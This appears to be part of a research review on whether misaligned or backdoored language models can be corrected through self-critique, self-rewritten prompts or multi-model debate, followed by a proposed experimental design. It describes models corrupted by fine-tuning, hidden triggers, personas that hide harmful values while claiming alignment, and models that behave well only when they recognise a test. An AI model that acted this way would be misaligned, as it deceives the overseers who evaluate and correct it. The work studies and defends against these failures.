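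They then built a system of several model calls that compared GPT-4o's output with its stated values and rewrote the output where the two differed. One version rewrote the reasoning and generated new advice from it, another rewrote only the finished advice, and a third rewrote the reasoning first and then the advice if necessary. Without rewriting, the match was 0.451 for direct advice and 0.432 for advice given after reasoning.

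| What the system rewrote | Match after one round | Match after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 0.431 | 0.444 |
| Reasoning, then advice if needed | 0.533 | 0.521 |
| Finished advice only | 0.539 | 0.577 |

Rewriting the advice worked much better than rewriting the reasoning, but the comparison was biased toward rewriting the advice. The system accepted a new version of the advice only if its score did not fall, and essentially the same automatic judge produced the final scores. Blinded human raters also favored rewriting the advice, though by a smaller margin. Excluding ties, they preferred the rewritten advice to the original 68% of the time after one round, compared with 57% for advice based on rewritten reasoning.

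None of these models was corrupted, and the study measured whether advice matched a model's own stated values, not whether those values were good. The same system could make a malicious model more consistently malicious. Researchers trying to correct such a model would have to replace its stated values with a benign constitution and test whether the model applied it fairly.

Revision may work better because, as *Reflect* reports, models are better at finding violations of principles in their own answers than at writing answers that comply from the start. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, built on that work by training five models to draft an answer, critique it under a constitution and revise it, all in one response. On principles absent from the training data, a judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original models with the same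 constitution in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. Bell and colleagues chose revision because of earlier research and did not compare it with training a model to reason first.

When given a harmful constitution, both the trained and the original models complied with harmful requests in no more than 0.4% of cases, so practice at applying principles did not make the models adopt bad ones. This is reassuring for aligned models but less so for corrupted ones, which might likewise get better at critique without accepting the benign principles they are given.

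No published experiment appears to have compared revising an answer with reasoning before answering in a corrupted model. Revision gives the model a concrete text to check for harm, but also an answer to defend. Of the three types of hint that Mirtaheri and Belkin tried, the most effective was an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, followed by a request to explain the reasoning. Constitutional AI may reduce this risk by prompting the model to find faults in its answer, whereas Howe and Carroll, in their main prompt for the harmless choices, asked it to find support. The wording of the request could therefore matter as much as whether the model reasons before or after answering.

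## Do further turns, self-rewriting and debate help?

After a corrupted model critiques its answer once, researchers can continue the conversation, let the model rewrite its own instructions over many rounds, or have it debate other models. More reflection might expose harm that the first critique missed, but the model's own arguments might also reinforce its bad values. The evidence is indirect because nearly all the models studied had uncorrupted weights.

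### Recovery later in a conversation

A model that has given a harmful answer sometimes returns to safe answers a few turns later, without being asked to reflect. *Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In the study, 48 master's students in Rome tried to get harmful output from Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, and the researchers analyzed 597 of the conversations. The students used only prompts, so the model's weights never changed.

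Llama Guard, a model trained to classify content, labeled every user message and every answer as safe or unsafe. A recovery is the first safe answer after an unsafe one, even if a later answer is unsafe again. In one conversation, a student wanted a table of insults for different racial groups. The model gave an unsafe first answer, recovered four turns later, relapsed on the next turn and recovered again on the turn after that.

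Both of those recoveries came after a harmless user message, so the model may have had nothing harmful to answer. A safe answer to a message that still tries to provoke harm would be better evidence of recovery. Sorokoletova and colleagues distinguish the two cases in their method but combine them in their totals.

The totals also depend on the classifier. The researchers ran the analysis with two versions of Llama Guard, one with about 1 billion parameters and one with about 8 billion.

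| Measure | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsafe answer | 202 | 193 |
| Conversations with a recovery | 87 | 66 |
| Conversations with several recoveries | 19 | 5 |
| Average unsafe turns before a recovery | 1.63 | 2.14 |
| Average safe turns after a recovery | 3.69 | 2.34 |
| Agreement with human labels | 77.1% | 69.5% |

The two versions flagged a similar number of conversations as unsafe, but the model recovered in 43% of them by the first version's count and 34% by the second's. For hateful content, the two counts included almost the same number of recoveries (28 and 27), but the average recovery lasted 5.8 turns in one and 2.3 in the other. A single wrong label in the middle of a harmful exchange can create both a false recovery and a false relapse. The human labels can't show which count is better because they cover whole conversations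 rather than single turns.

Students usually moved on once an attack had worked, so the model had little chance to recover, which probably lowered both counts. Even a perfect classifier could not show why the model's output became safe again.

### Which conversations move a model away from its default character

What the user talks about can also change which character the model plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They recorded each model's average internal activity in every role. The characters differed most in how closely they resembled the ordinary assistant, and the researchers captured this difference in one direction, the Assistant Axis:

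v = (average activity as the default assistant) − (average activity across the other roles).

The further a model's activity h extends along v, the more it is acting as the assistant.

Lu and colleagues then had another AI system play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to their default character when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that moved them furthest included demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe what its experience is like. Requests to edit a text, explain something technical or give practical instructions kept them near the default.

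The effect of self-critique may depend on how researchers ask for it. Revising an answer under a constitution resembles editing, which keeps a model close to the Assistant persona, while an open invitation to examine its nature and values resembles the conversations that move it away. If a model's good values belong to that persona, open-ended reflection could weaken the persona it is meant to restore. This is an inference from how the models responded to users, since Lu and colleagues did not test self-critique.

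Moving away from the default is a risk factor for harmful answers, but isn't necessarily harmful in itself. Models further from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, although both were about equally far from the assistant. In a model fine-tuned to be malicious, the default character may itself be harmful, so moving away from it could be an improvement.

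In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it complied with a series of unethical requests. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, without asking the model to criticize anything. The model's activity returned to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request, about getting a fake passport, in half of the repeated attempts. A corrupted model that improves after several rounds of self-critique might therefore have improved just as much after several rounds of ordinary work.

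Such a recovery may not last. A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the latest user message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation, and much less on its position one turn earlier. A model that returns to the assistant persona after a helpful question could leave it again after a provocative one.

The researchers could also hold a model near the assistant by adjusting its activity at several layers:

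h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

This rule acts only when activity along the axis falls below a threshold τ, adding back enough of v to raise the activity to τ. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious persona, without lowering scores on capability tests. That is good evidence that position on the axis affects behavior, but the correction came from the researchers, not from the model's own reflection.

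### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A model that can rewrite its system prompt carries its conclusions into later conversations. Stroganov (2026) gave this ability to six models from four companies in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*. Each model began with an empty system prompt. In every round it drafted a new prompt, tested the draft in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, discarded it or declared that no further change was needed.

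The instructions came in three versions. The model had no goal in one, was to make itself happier in another, and was to make a better version of itself in the last, which didn't define "better". Each model went through each version three times, for a total of 54 runs. Most had a limit of 20 rounds, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity were values in at least five of each model's nine runs. They usually appeared in the first prompt a model wrote, and GPT-4o kept this vocabulary through all 101 rounds. No model adopted deception, manipulation or harm as a value, even when it had no assigned goal.

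The wording was less stable than this suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that it had used earlier. Some of these words disappeared because the model shortened its prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentions helpfulness, but that doesn't show that the model stopped being helpful.

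Conversely, the wording can change a great deal while the behavior stays the same. In round 50 of the long run, GPT-4o replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", kept the structure of the prompt, and described the result as a "remarkable evolution". To check such claims, Stroganov generated answers under an old prompt and its replacement, then had the same model choose between them without being told which prompt had produced which. A choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. The last column of the table covers the runs in which models tried to improve themselves.

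| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop (of 9) | Drafts it rejected | New prompt better / worse / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 71.6% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68.2% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18.1% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 15.8% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 43.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.6% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

GPT-4o could not reliably tell its new answers from its old ones in any of the 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 more often preferred its answers from before the changes. Most of the Claude models' gains came from their first prompt, which replaced an empty one. More rounds of reflection therefore brought little improvement that the models themselves could detect, though an independent judge might have reached different verdicts.

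The stable values fit the view that reflection serves whatever values a model has. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values outside the experiment, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. But every model started out uncorrupted, so the recovery view predicts much the same result. The experiment also measured values only by the wording of the prompts. A corrupted model with an inverted persona, which behaves harmfully but describes itself as aligned, might write "be honest" in its prompt for 100 rounds and go on giving harmful advice. A model with a coherent malicious persona might write its harmful aims into its prompt, and every later conversation would begin with them.

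The models' descriptions of themselves changed more than their stated values did. In one run aimed at happiness, GPT-4o began by saying that as an AI it doesn't experience emotions as humans do. By the tenth round it no longer mentioned being an AI, and it ended with "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". This fits the finding that models move away from the assistant persona when they reflect on their own nature, though Stroganov did not measure the models' internal activity.

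### Coding agents that revise their values

Written values can affect what a model does as well as what it writes about itself. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested this with agents running on Claude Opus 5. Each agent improved a program over 15 sessions, and some read a short statement of values at the start of every session. Each statement was based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values and favored openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement or self-transcendence. The openness statement, for example, told the agent to prefer a bold transformation to a safe, incremental one. Other agents received no statement or an irrelevant text of similar length.

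Across six tasks, the openness agents scored higher than agents without values, and the conservation agents scored lower. The openness agents also wrote longer and more complex programs on average. None of the values was harmful, but the result shows that a few lines of text can influence many decisions the task leaves open.

On one task, a geometry problem from a programming contest, Liang and colleagues also let the agents revise their values in every session. The openness agents' average score fell from about 572,000 to 557,000, and the conservation agents' average rose from 512,000 to 537,000. Both moved toward the score of the agents without values, about 550,000. The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank to a third.

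Trying to score well might explain why the conservation agents became less cautious, but not why the openness agents got worse. The revised statements grew to several times their original length and became more specific to the task, so the original values may have had less influence. Or the model may have returned to its ordinary habits once it could edit its assigned values. If so, a model corrupted only by its prompt might drift back toward benign behavior when allowed to rewrite that prompt. A model with corrupted weights would have benign habits to return to only if some survived the corruption. The experiment measured performance on a single task, so it is only weak evidence about moral values.

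### When debate should help

Other models can supply what a corrupted model may lack, a standard that its own corruption hasn't affected. A simple vote shows when this should work. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, and each has probability p of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The first term is the probability that all three models are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. The majority is right 78% of the time when p = 0.7, which is better than any one model, but only 35% of the time when p = 0.4, which is worse. If the models always make the same errors, voting doesn't change accuracy.

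A group of corrupted models could fail on both counts. Weckauff and colleagues' corrupted models made the same errors in rating harm even though they were trained on different data, and copies of a single corrupted model would probably have even more errors in common.

In debate, models exchange arguments as well as vote. A good argument from one model can lead others to correct their wrong answers, but a model that just adopts the others' answer no longer contributes an independent opinion.

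*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) found large gains on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several players, who may be truth-tellers, liars or spies, who can lie or tell the truth. The models have to work out each player's role from what the players say. Teams of models proposed solutions, discussed the players one at a time and revised their answers. The accuracy of individual models rose from 35% to 77% on puzzles with four players and from 23% to 45% on puzzles with eight. Some of this gain may not come from debate, because going through a puzzle player by player might have helped a model working alone.

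The gains depended heavily on whether the group's initial majority was correct. Models that began in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When they began in an incorrect majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases and the weaker Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. These rare corrections contributed the most to a team's final accuracy. A team of different strong models also did slightly better than three copies of one strong model, as the argument from independent errors predicts, though differences in ability could explain some of this.

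Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate often made answers worse. They formed ten teams of three models from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered a question, read the others' reasoning and updated its answer twice. They then compared the majority answer after debate with the majority answer before it. Debate lowered accuracy for all ten teams on common-sense questions and for seven on MMLU, but raised it for six on school mathematics. In the worst case, the MMLU accuracy of a team of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%.

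When models changed between right and wrong answers, they more often went from right to wrong. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce this conformity by promising the models a reward for each correct answer, but changes from right to wrong did not become less common, and in many cases they became more common. The debate prompt may have contributed, since it told the models to use the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and give an updated answer. These models were small or inexpensive, and newer ones are far more capable. In Wu and colleagues' study, stronger models were better at resisting a wrong majority.

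### Whether the results extend to values

Both studies used questions with known answers, so their results apply only partly to values. The tendency to conform could plausibly carry over because it doesn't depend on the subject, but the gains from argument may not. In a logic puzzle, one model can prove another wrong, and even a weak model can check some of the steps. Moral questions usually don't allow such proof and are closer to the common-sense questions, on which every team did worse after debating.

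Debate could also produce benign answers through conformity. A corrupted model that argues with two uncorrupted ones might give up a harmful answer simply because it is outnumbered, then return to it when questioned alone. If most of the models were corrupted, the same pressure could make an uncorrupted model give up a good answer.

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuasion from Within* that a single malicious debater can pull a group toward wrong answers, so outnumbering malicious debaters offers limited protection. None of these three debate studies had corrupted and uncorrupted models argue about a moral question, so they don't show whether the corrupted models would learn from the argument, merely agree with it, or win.

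## How to design a test that separates correction from rationalization

To separate the three views, researchers need to corrupt a model, have it critique its own answers, train it on the results, and then question it with no critique in the prompt. They also need to give copies of the corrupted model the same amount of training without critique, because ordinary benign training often repairs corrupted models. Africa and Mani came closest to this design, but they gave their models no constitution. Howe and Carroll used constitutions but did not train models on the resulting reasoning.

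The simplest version of the experiment uses one open model and one harmful dataset, such as bad medical advice:

1. Fine-tune the model on the bad advice, confirm that its answers to unrelated questions have become harmful, and save the weights. Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the corruption failed.
2. Have the corrupted model answer several thousand prompts that will not appear in the final tests.
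3. Have it criticize and revise each answer under a benign constitution.
4. Train one copy of the corrupted model on the revised answers, and give other copies control training.
5. Remove the constitution and the critique instruction, then put the same new questions to every copy and to the uncorrupted original.

A test on one corrupted model shows whether self-critique helped that model. To learn why, researchers have to vary the corruption, the critic and the constitution. Four kinds of corruption at two strengths, with three critics and four constitutions, make 96 combinations. Repeating each with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, would take 480 training runs. Changing one factor at a time requires only ten combinations but misses interactions between factors, so it is worth adding a few cases where the competing views' predictions differ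 most, such as a malicious character that writes its own constitution.

### Varying the corruption

If a model with a malicious persona in its prompt critiques itself well and a fine-tuned model doesn't, the change in the fine-tuned model's weights probably prevents good critique. But prompting can't substitute for fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the corrupting data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data tended to draw more harmful answers (the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73). Models with a prompted persona showed no such trend.

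A test that uses narrow fine-tuning is more informative with two datasets than with one. In the Qwen model that Weckauff and colleagues used, training on bad medical advice produced a coherent persona, while training on bad legal advice produced an inverted one. Giving both fine-tuned models the same critique and comparing their responses would show whether a model's description of itself affects how it responds.

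Rationalization is most likely in a model trained to be a fully malicious character, because that training is meant to instill harmful values. Researchers should compare this model with a narrowly fine-tuned one that gives harmful answers about as often. If critique helps only the narrow model, the character's more coherent values probably explain the difference.

The last kind of corruption is a hidden trigger, which makes a model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. One copy of the model should critique answers to prompts with the trigger, and another copy should critique answers to prompts without it. Kolář's method repaired such a model only after the trigger had exposed the bad behavior. If critiquing answers to prompts without the trigger also reduced the triggered harm, that would be strong evidence of correction, because the critic would never have seen that harm.

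Researchers can vary the strength of the corruption by saving the weights when the model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and again at 40%. On the recovery view, critique should work until corruption damages the model's judgment, so success at 10% and failure at 40% would suggest that the damage occurs in between. Each strength needs its own controls because self-distillation can reduce mild corruption but worsen strong corruption.

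### Varying the critic and the constitution

The critic can be the corrupted model, a clean copy saved before the corruption, or another model. The clean copy is the same size as the corrupted model and writes in a similar style, so a difference between their results mostly reflects how corruption affected the critic. If the clean copy does much better, the corrupted model's judgment is impaired. If the two do equally well, either the corrupted model's judgment has survived or the critic's judgment hardly affects the result.

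Researchers can separate those possibilities by dividing the critic's work. In one arm, the corrupted model decides which answers need revision and the clean copy rewrites them. In another, the clean copy decides and the corrupted model rewrites. A corrupted model might be good at writing safe answers on request but bad at noticing which answers need revision.

Using a different, more capable model as the critic shows how much good outside criticism can achieve, but that model also brings its own style and knowledge. Africa and Mani replaced up to half of the training answers for a reward-hacking Llama 8B model with answers from other models. Answers from an ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size reduced the reward hacking further, but answers from a 70B model made the improvement smaller, so a stronger critic is not necessarily a better source of training data.

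A neutral constitution asks only for a better answer and leaves the model to decide what "better" means. If it works as well as a benign constitution, the benign constitution's moral principles contribute little. A harmful constitution tests whether the model simply follows the text. The uncorrupted original should also receive the harmful constitution, since the second view predicts that each model will twist principles that oppose its values, so the original should twist the harmful constitution just as the corrupted model twists the benign one.

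The model can also write its own constitution before it sees any of its answers. People who don't know which model wrote which constitution should rate how benign the principles are. If a corrupted model writes harmful principles but improves when it critiques its answers using the researchers' benign ones, the standard came from the researchers. If it writes benign principles, and using them for self-critique reduces harm in every test, the model had kept a usable standard.

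### Control training

No single control can account for everything else that changes during critique, so the experiment needs several:

- Training on unrelated data shows what any further training does. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU are one option. Tagade and colleagues also list a task in which the model counts the words in a summary, which has even less to do with values.
- Self-distillation on the model's unreviewed first answers shows the effect of training on its own text.
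- Rewriting without moral content shows the effect of a second attempt. The model gets an instruction such as "make this answer clearer" and trains on the rewritten answers.

The rewriting control is the closest match to critique because the same model revises the same first drafts to the same prompts. Rewriting alone might reduce harm considerably. Lu and colleagues found that requests to edit text keep a model close to its ordinary assistant persona, so a corrupted model may drop some bad advice while only trying to improve the prose. Researchers should measure any benefit they credit to moral criticism against this control.

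All the arms need the same number of examples, the same number of training steps and answers of similar length. Length matters because a rapid recovery that Rao and colleagues observed largely disappeared when they shortened the safe answers. Critiques tend to lengthen answers by adding warnings, so researchers may have to ask for clearer rewrites of a fixed length or drop the longest revisions.

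A control dataset can change a model's behavior through its content, even when the amount of training is matched. Weckauff and colleagues trained corrupted models on 600 further examples of one of three kinds. Examples in which the assistant claimed to be conscious reduced harmful answers, as did examples in which it denied being conscious. Examples in which it claimed to be self-aware did not have the same effect. Most people would probably have called all three kinds irrelevant to bad financial advice, so relying on a single "unrelated" dataset as the control is risky.

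### Measuring behavior

The main outcome is the rate of harmful answers to new questions, as scored by an independent judge. Harmless questions and openly harmful requests need separate scores. Rao and colleagues found little sign of emergent misalignment on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, because the corrupted model mostly gave bad answers to harmless questions. Africa and Mani's training reduced emergent misalignment while compliance with harmful requests rose, so a test with only harmless questions could have missed the rise.

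The new questions should also vary in how closely they resemble the corrupting data. If most of them are unlike it, even an untreated model will look fairly safe. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark of 3,202 items that scores eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They exclude items on the subject of the fine-tuning data so that the score reflects how far the harm has spread. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often scored very differently on individual behaviors. A critique might eliminate abusive language but leave dangerous advice untouched, and a single average would hide the difference.

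The harm rate depends on how incoherent answers and refusals are counted. Suppose a damaged model gives 20 coherent answers out of 100, and 10 of those 20 are harmful. Its harm rate is 10% of all answers but 50% of the coherent ones. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers pushed a model's activity further and further toward misalignment, and at the strongest setting every coherent answer was misaligned. Researchers should report both rates and the number of coherent answers. A model that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero, so refusals of harmless questions should count against the model. Domingues and colleagues treat a refusal as a safe response to a dangerous request but exclude it when a question has a correct answer.

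Self-reports are worth collecting because the views disagree about them, but they are unstable and can't replace tests of behavior. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*) and found that reordering the questions could shift the results substantially. Prompts for misaligned personas tended to make the answers more variable. A test should therefore run each questionnaire many times, with the questions in random order. Tagade and colleagues used a simpler measure, asking each model "Who are you?" 100 times. After most kinds of corruption, the models gave many different identities and often named the wrong developer. If critique restored a stable identity while harm stayed the same, it would have repaired only the self-description.

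Revealed preferences are harder to fake than self-reports. Maiya and colleagues told models to choose between pairs of traits without naming their choice. They used 25,000 such choices to give each trait an Elo score, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. A corrected model should move back toward the original model's ranking, choosing traits such as "supportive" over hostile ones about as often as the original does.

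To test for conditional misalignment, researchers need pairs of questions that differ only in a cue from the corrupting data. Dubiński and colleagues asked a model trained on poisonous fish recipes about boredom on a road trip and about boredom on a fishing trip. A model corrupted with bad medical advice might get the same question from a patient and from a tourist. The original, uncorrupted model has to answer the cued questions too, because some cues could provoke bad answers from any model.

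Agentic tasks test whether the model's actions also improve. The scenarios that Tagade and colleagues used provide no working tools, so they are safe to run but measure a model's willingness to act, not what it would manage to do.

### Sorting the critiques

The critiques show how a model reached its revised answer. The rubric below applies to critiques of answers that people have already judged harmful. In the example, a user wants to lose weight quickly, and the corrupted model has recommended a near-starvation diet.

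| Label | The critic's comment | The revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Explains that eating so little could damage the user's heart | Recommends gradual weight loss |
| Rationalization | Mentions the danger but argues that the diet respects the user's wish for fast results | Keeps the diet |
| Failure to notice | Asks for shorter sentences and a friendlier tone | Keeps the diet in better prose |
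| Empty agreement | Calls the answer harmful and irresponsible without saying why | Keeps the diet and adds a warning |

Some critiques will condemn an answer in general terms and still lead to a safe revision. Raters should label these critiques as empty agreement and record separately that the revision was safe. Many such cases would support the superficial view, as when Liu and colleagues' small models removed bias that they could not identify. Even a critique labeled "correction" shows only that the model fixed one answer, so the tests with new questions are needed to determine whether the model itself has been corrected.

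When a critique praises a harmful answer, the model may be rationalizing or may have failed to detect the harm. To distinguish the two, researchers can ask the same model in a new conversation whether a near-starvation diet is dangerous, without mentioning that it recommended one. If it answers yes but its critique defends the diet, it is probably rationalizing. Researchers can also reverse the principles in the constitution and repeat the critique. If both critiques cite the principles as support for the same diet, the model is following neither version.

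The critic should also review harmless answers, mixed at random with the harmful ones. Otherwise a critic that condemns every answer would appear to judge accurately.

A capable model can sort most of the critiques if people check its work. Howe and Carroll told their Gemini rater to look for signs such as logical jumps and vague statements, and one of the two researchers rated 50 examples on the same five-point scale. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46. But all 50 examples came from a single round of one harmless setting, so the check provides little evidence of how well the model rates reasoning about harmful requests. A better check would draw critiques from every arm and have at least two people label them without knowing which arm they came from.

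Raters should judge the answer before they read the critique, because a good excuse can change their judgment. Howe and Carroll used Llama 3 8B to check whether answers followed the constitution. It caught some violations when it was given only the answer, but approved them when it was also given the reasoning. The larger Gemini model made this mistake at most twice in about 60 cases.

Agreement between raters needs to be adjusted for chance. If two people each labeled 90% of critiques "correction" at random, they would agree 82% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), would be zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends chance-adjusted measures for safety judges, whose agreement also depends on the type of harm.

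### A worked example

Suppose the corrupted model gives harmful answers to 40% of new questions. The rate falls to 30% if the model is trained on answers rewritten for clarity, which is the control, and to 25% if it is trained on answers rewritten after self-critique. Without the control, researchers would attribute the full drop of 15 percentage points to critique, when 10 of those points come from training on rewritten answers and only 5 from critique.

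Those 5 points are much harder to detect than the 15. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed in each arm is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 30% and 25%, n is about 1,250. With rates of 40% and 25%, n is only about 150. A study can therefore easily be large enough to detect the misleading difference between 40% and 25% but far too small to detect the difference that matters, between 30% and 25%.

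The formula assumes independent answers, but answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. One question about painkillers may draw harmful advice nearly every time and another almost never. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard adjustment from survey sampling, which multiplies the required number of answers by

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With 50 answers per question and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 0.1 × 49 = 5.9. Each arm then needs about 7,360 answers, or 147 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring such groupings can make a result look much more precise than it is. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the usual one.

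More answers to the same questions add little, as the table shows for a correlation of 0.1.

| Answers per question | Questions per arm | Total answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 237 | 2,370 |
| 50 | 147 | 7,360 |
| 100 | 136 | 13,600 |

The experiment needs at least 125 questions, however many answers the model gives to each. The eight questions commonly used in research on emergent misalignment are far too few. Fifty answers to each of those eight give about as much information as 68 independent answers, which is enough to detect a fall from 30% to about 11% but not a much smaller one.

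Asking every arm the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed, because researchers can then compare the arms question by question, as Miller recommends. If per-question harm rates have a correlation of 0.5 between two arms, about 85 questions are enough instead of 147. Researchers should estimate both correlations in a small pilot before choosing the final number of questions.

Asking each model more questions can't make up for too few training runs. Dubiński and colleagues trained several models on identical data with different seeds and prompted them with "When roleplaying, be funny!" Some models never identified themselves as Hitler, while others did up to 90% of the time. If harm rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point benefit would take about 16 training runs per arm, even with unlimited questions. Starting the critique and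 control arms from the same corrupted weights removes some of this variation. Tagade and colleagues matched their seeds in this way but used only five. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, a statistical test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time may give them 8% to 12% of the time.

The experiment has many arms and outcomes, so some differences will look significant by chance. The researchers should name one main comparison in advance, such as critique against rewriting on ordinary new questions. For the other comparisons, they can use Holm's method, which is available in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models. The method tests the smallest of k p-values against 0.05/k, the next against 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

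### Errors and bias in the judge

A judge that misses some harm makes every arm look safer. If researchers know its sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it catches) and its specificity (the share of harmless answers it passes), they can correct the measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

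*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's judgments with human labels on 320 answers, without telling the raters which condition each answer came from. The model's sensitivity was 0.851 and its specificity 0.989. In the worked example, a judge with these values would measure rates of 26.3% and 22.1% instead of the true 30% and 25%. The gap would shrink from 5 points to 4.2, and the number of independent answers needed would rise from about 1,250 to 1,630.

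The larger danger is a judge that makes different errors in different arms. Suppose critique doesn't reduce harm and both arms are harmful 30% of the time, but the model in the critique arm has learned to surround bad advice with polite warnings. If this lowers the judge's sensitivity in that arm from 0.851 to 0.70, the measured harm rate is 21.8% there and 26.3% in the other arm. Critique would appear to reduce harm by 4.5 points, nearly the whole effect in the worked example. People therefore have to label a sample from each arm, and the correction should use each arm's own error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that corrections based on small samples can be unstable, so a few dozen labels per arm are not enough.

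Judges also have biases unrelated to harm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists biases toward answers in certain positions, longer answers, a particular style, and text from the judge's own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) varies the judge's family and tests every combination of judge and model. Kolář used a larger Qwen model to score a smaller one, and Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air both to teach the personas and to judge which traits the trained models chose. Neither choice proves the scores are wrong, but a judge from an unrelated family would remove the doubt about family bias.

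Domingues and colleagues use two judges from different families, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. They calculate the change from the original model for each judge, then average the two changes, so the judges don't need to use the scale the same way. The judges should see only the question and the answer, with answers in random order and no sign of which arm produced them.

Human checks are also necessary because graded scores can be less reliable than they look. Li and colleagues compared their judge's 0-to-100 evilness scores with human scores on 200 answers and found a rank correlation of only 0.60. They considered this adequate for finding broad trends, but it would be a weak basis for claiming a 5-point difference.

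### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Self-critique could make recognition more likely, because training on thousands of ethical reviews may teach a model what a safety question looks like. The critique arm would then improve more on the tests than in ordinary use, while the control arms would not show this gap.

Test awareness doesn't always make models look safer. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models, 24 of which could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. Presenting requests as hypothetical lowered outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points, and reframing harmful requests sometimes raised compliance, by up to 30 points.

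The best safeguard is to ask each question in several forms. One can look like a benchmark item, another like a real user's message with typos and irrelevant details, and a third can be labeled as a test. If critique beats the control only in the benchmark and labeled forms, it has taught the model to behave well when observed. The comparison has to be between the critique and control arms, since realistic wording might change any model's harm rate.

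Researchers can also look for signs of test awareness in what a model writes, but the absence of such signs is little evidence that the model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that whether a model represents a test internally does not always match whether it mentions one. The study also found test awareness in base models, before any training as an assistant, so safety training can't be its only cause. A probe of the model's internal activity would show whether critique had strengthened this awareness. When models mention a test, *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends recording how they describe it, because different descriptions go with different behavior.

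### Handling corrupted weights

The experiment creates dozens of models with harmful values, some designed to hide those values. Their weights should stay on restricted machines, with a record of who has used them. Agentic tests should run without internet access or real accounts. Maiya and colleagues restricted access to the weights of their malicious persona. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) suggests publishing code and overall results while placing extra safeguards on harmful training data.

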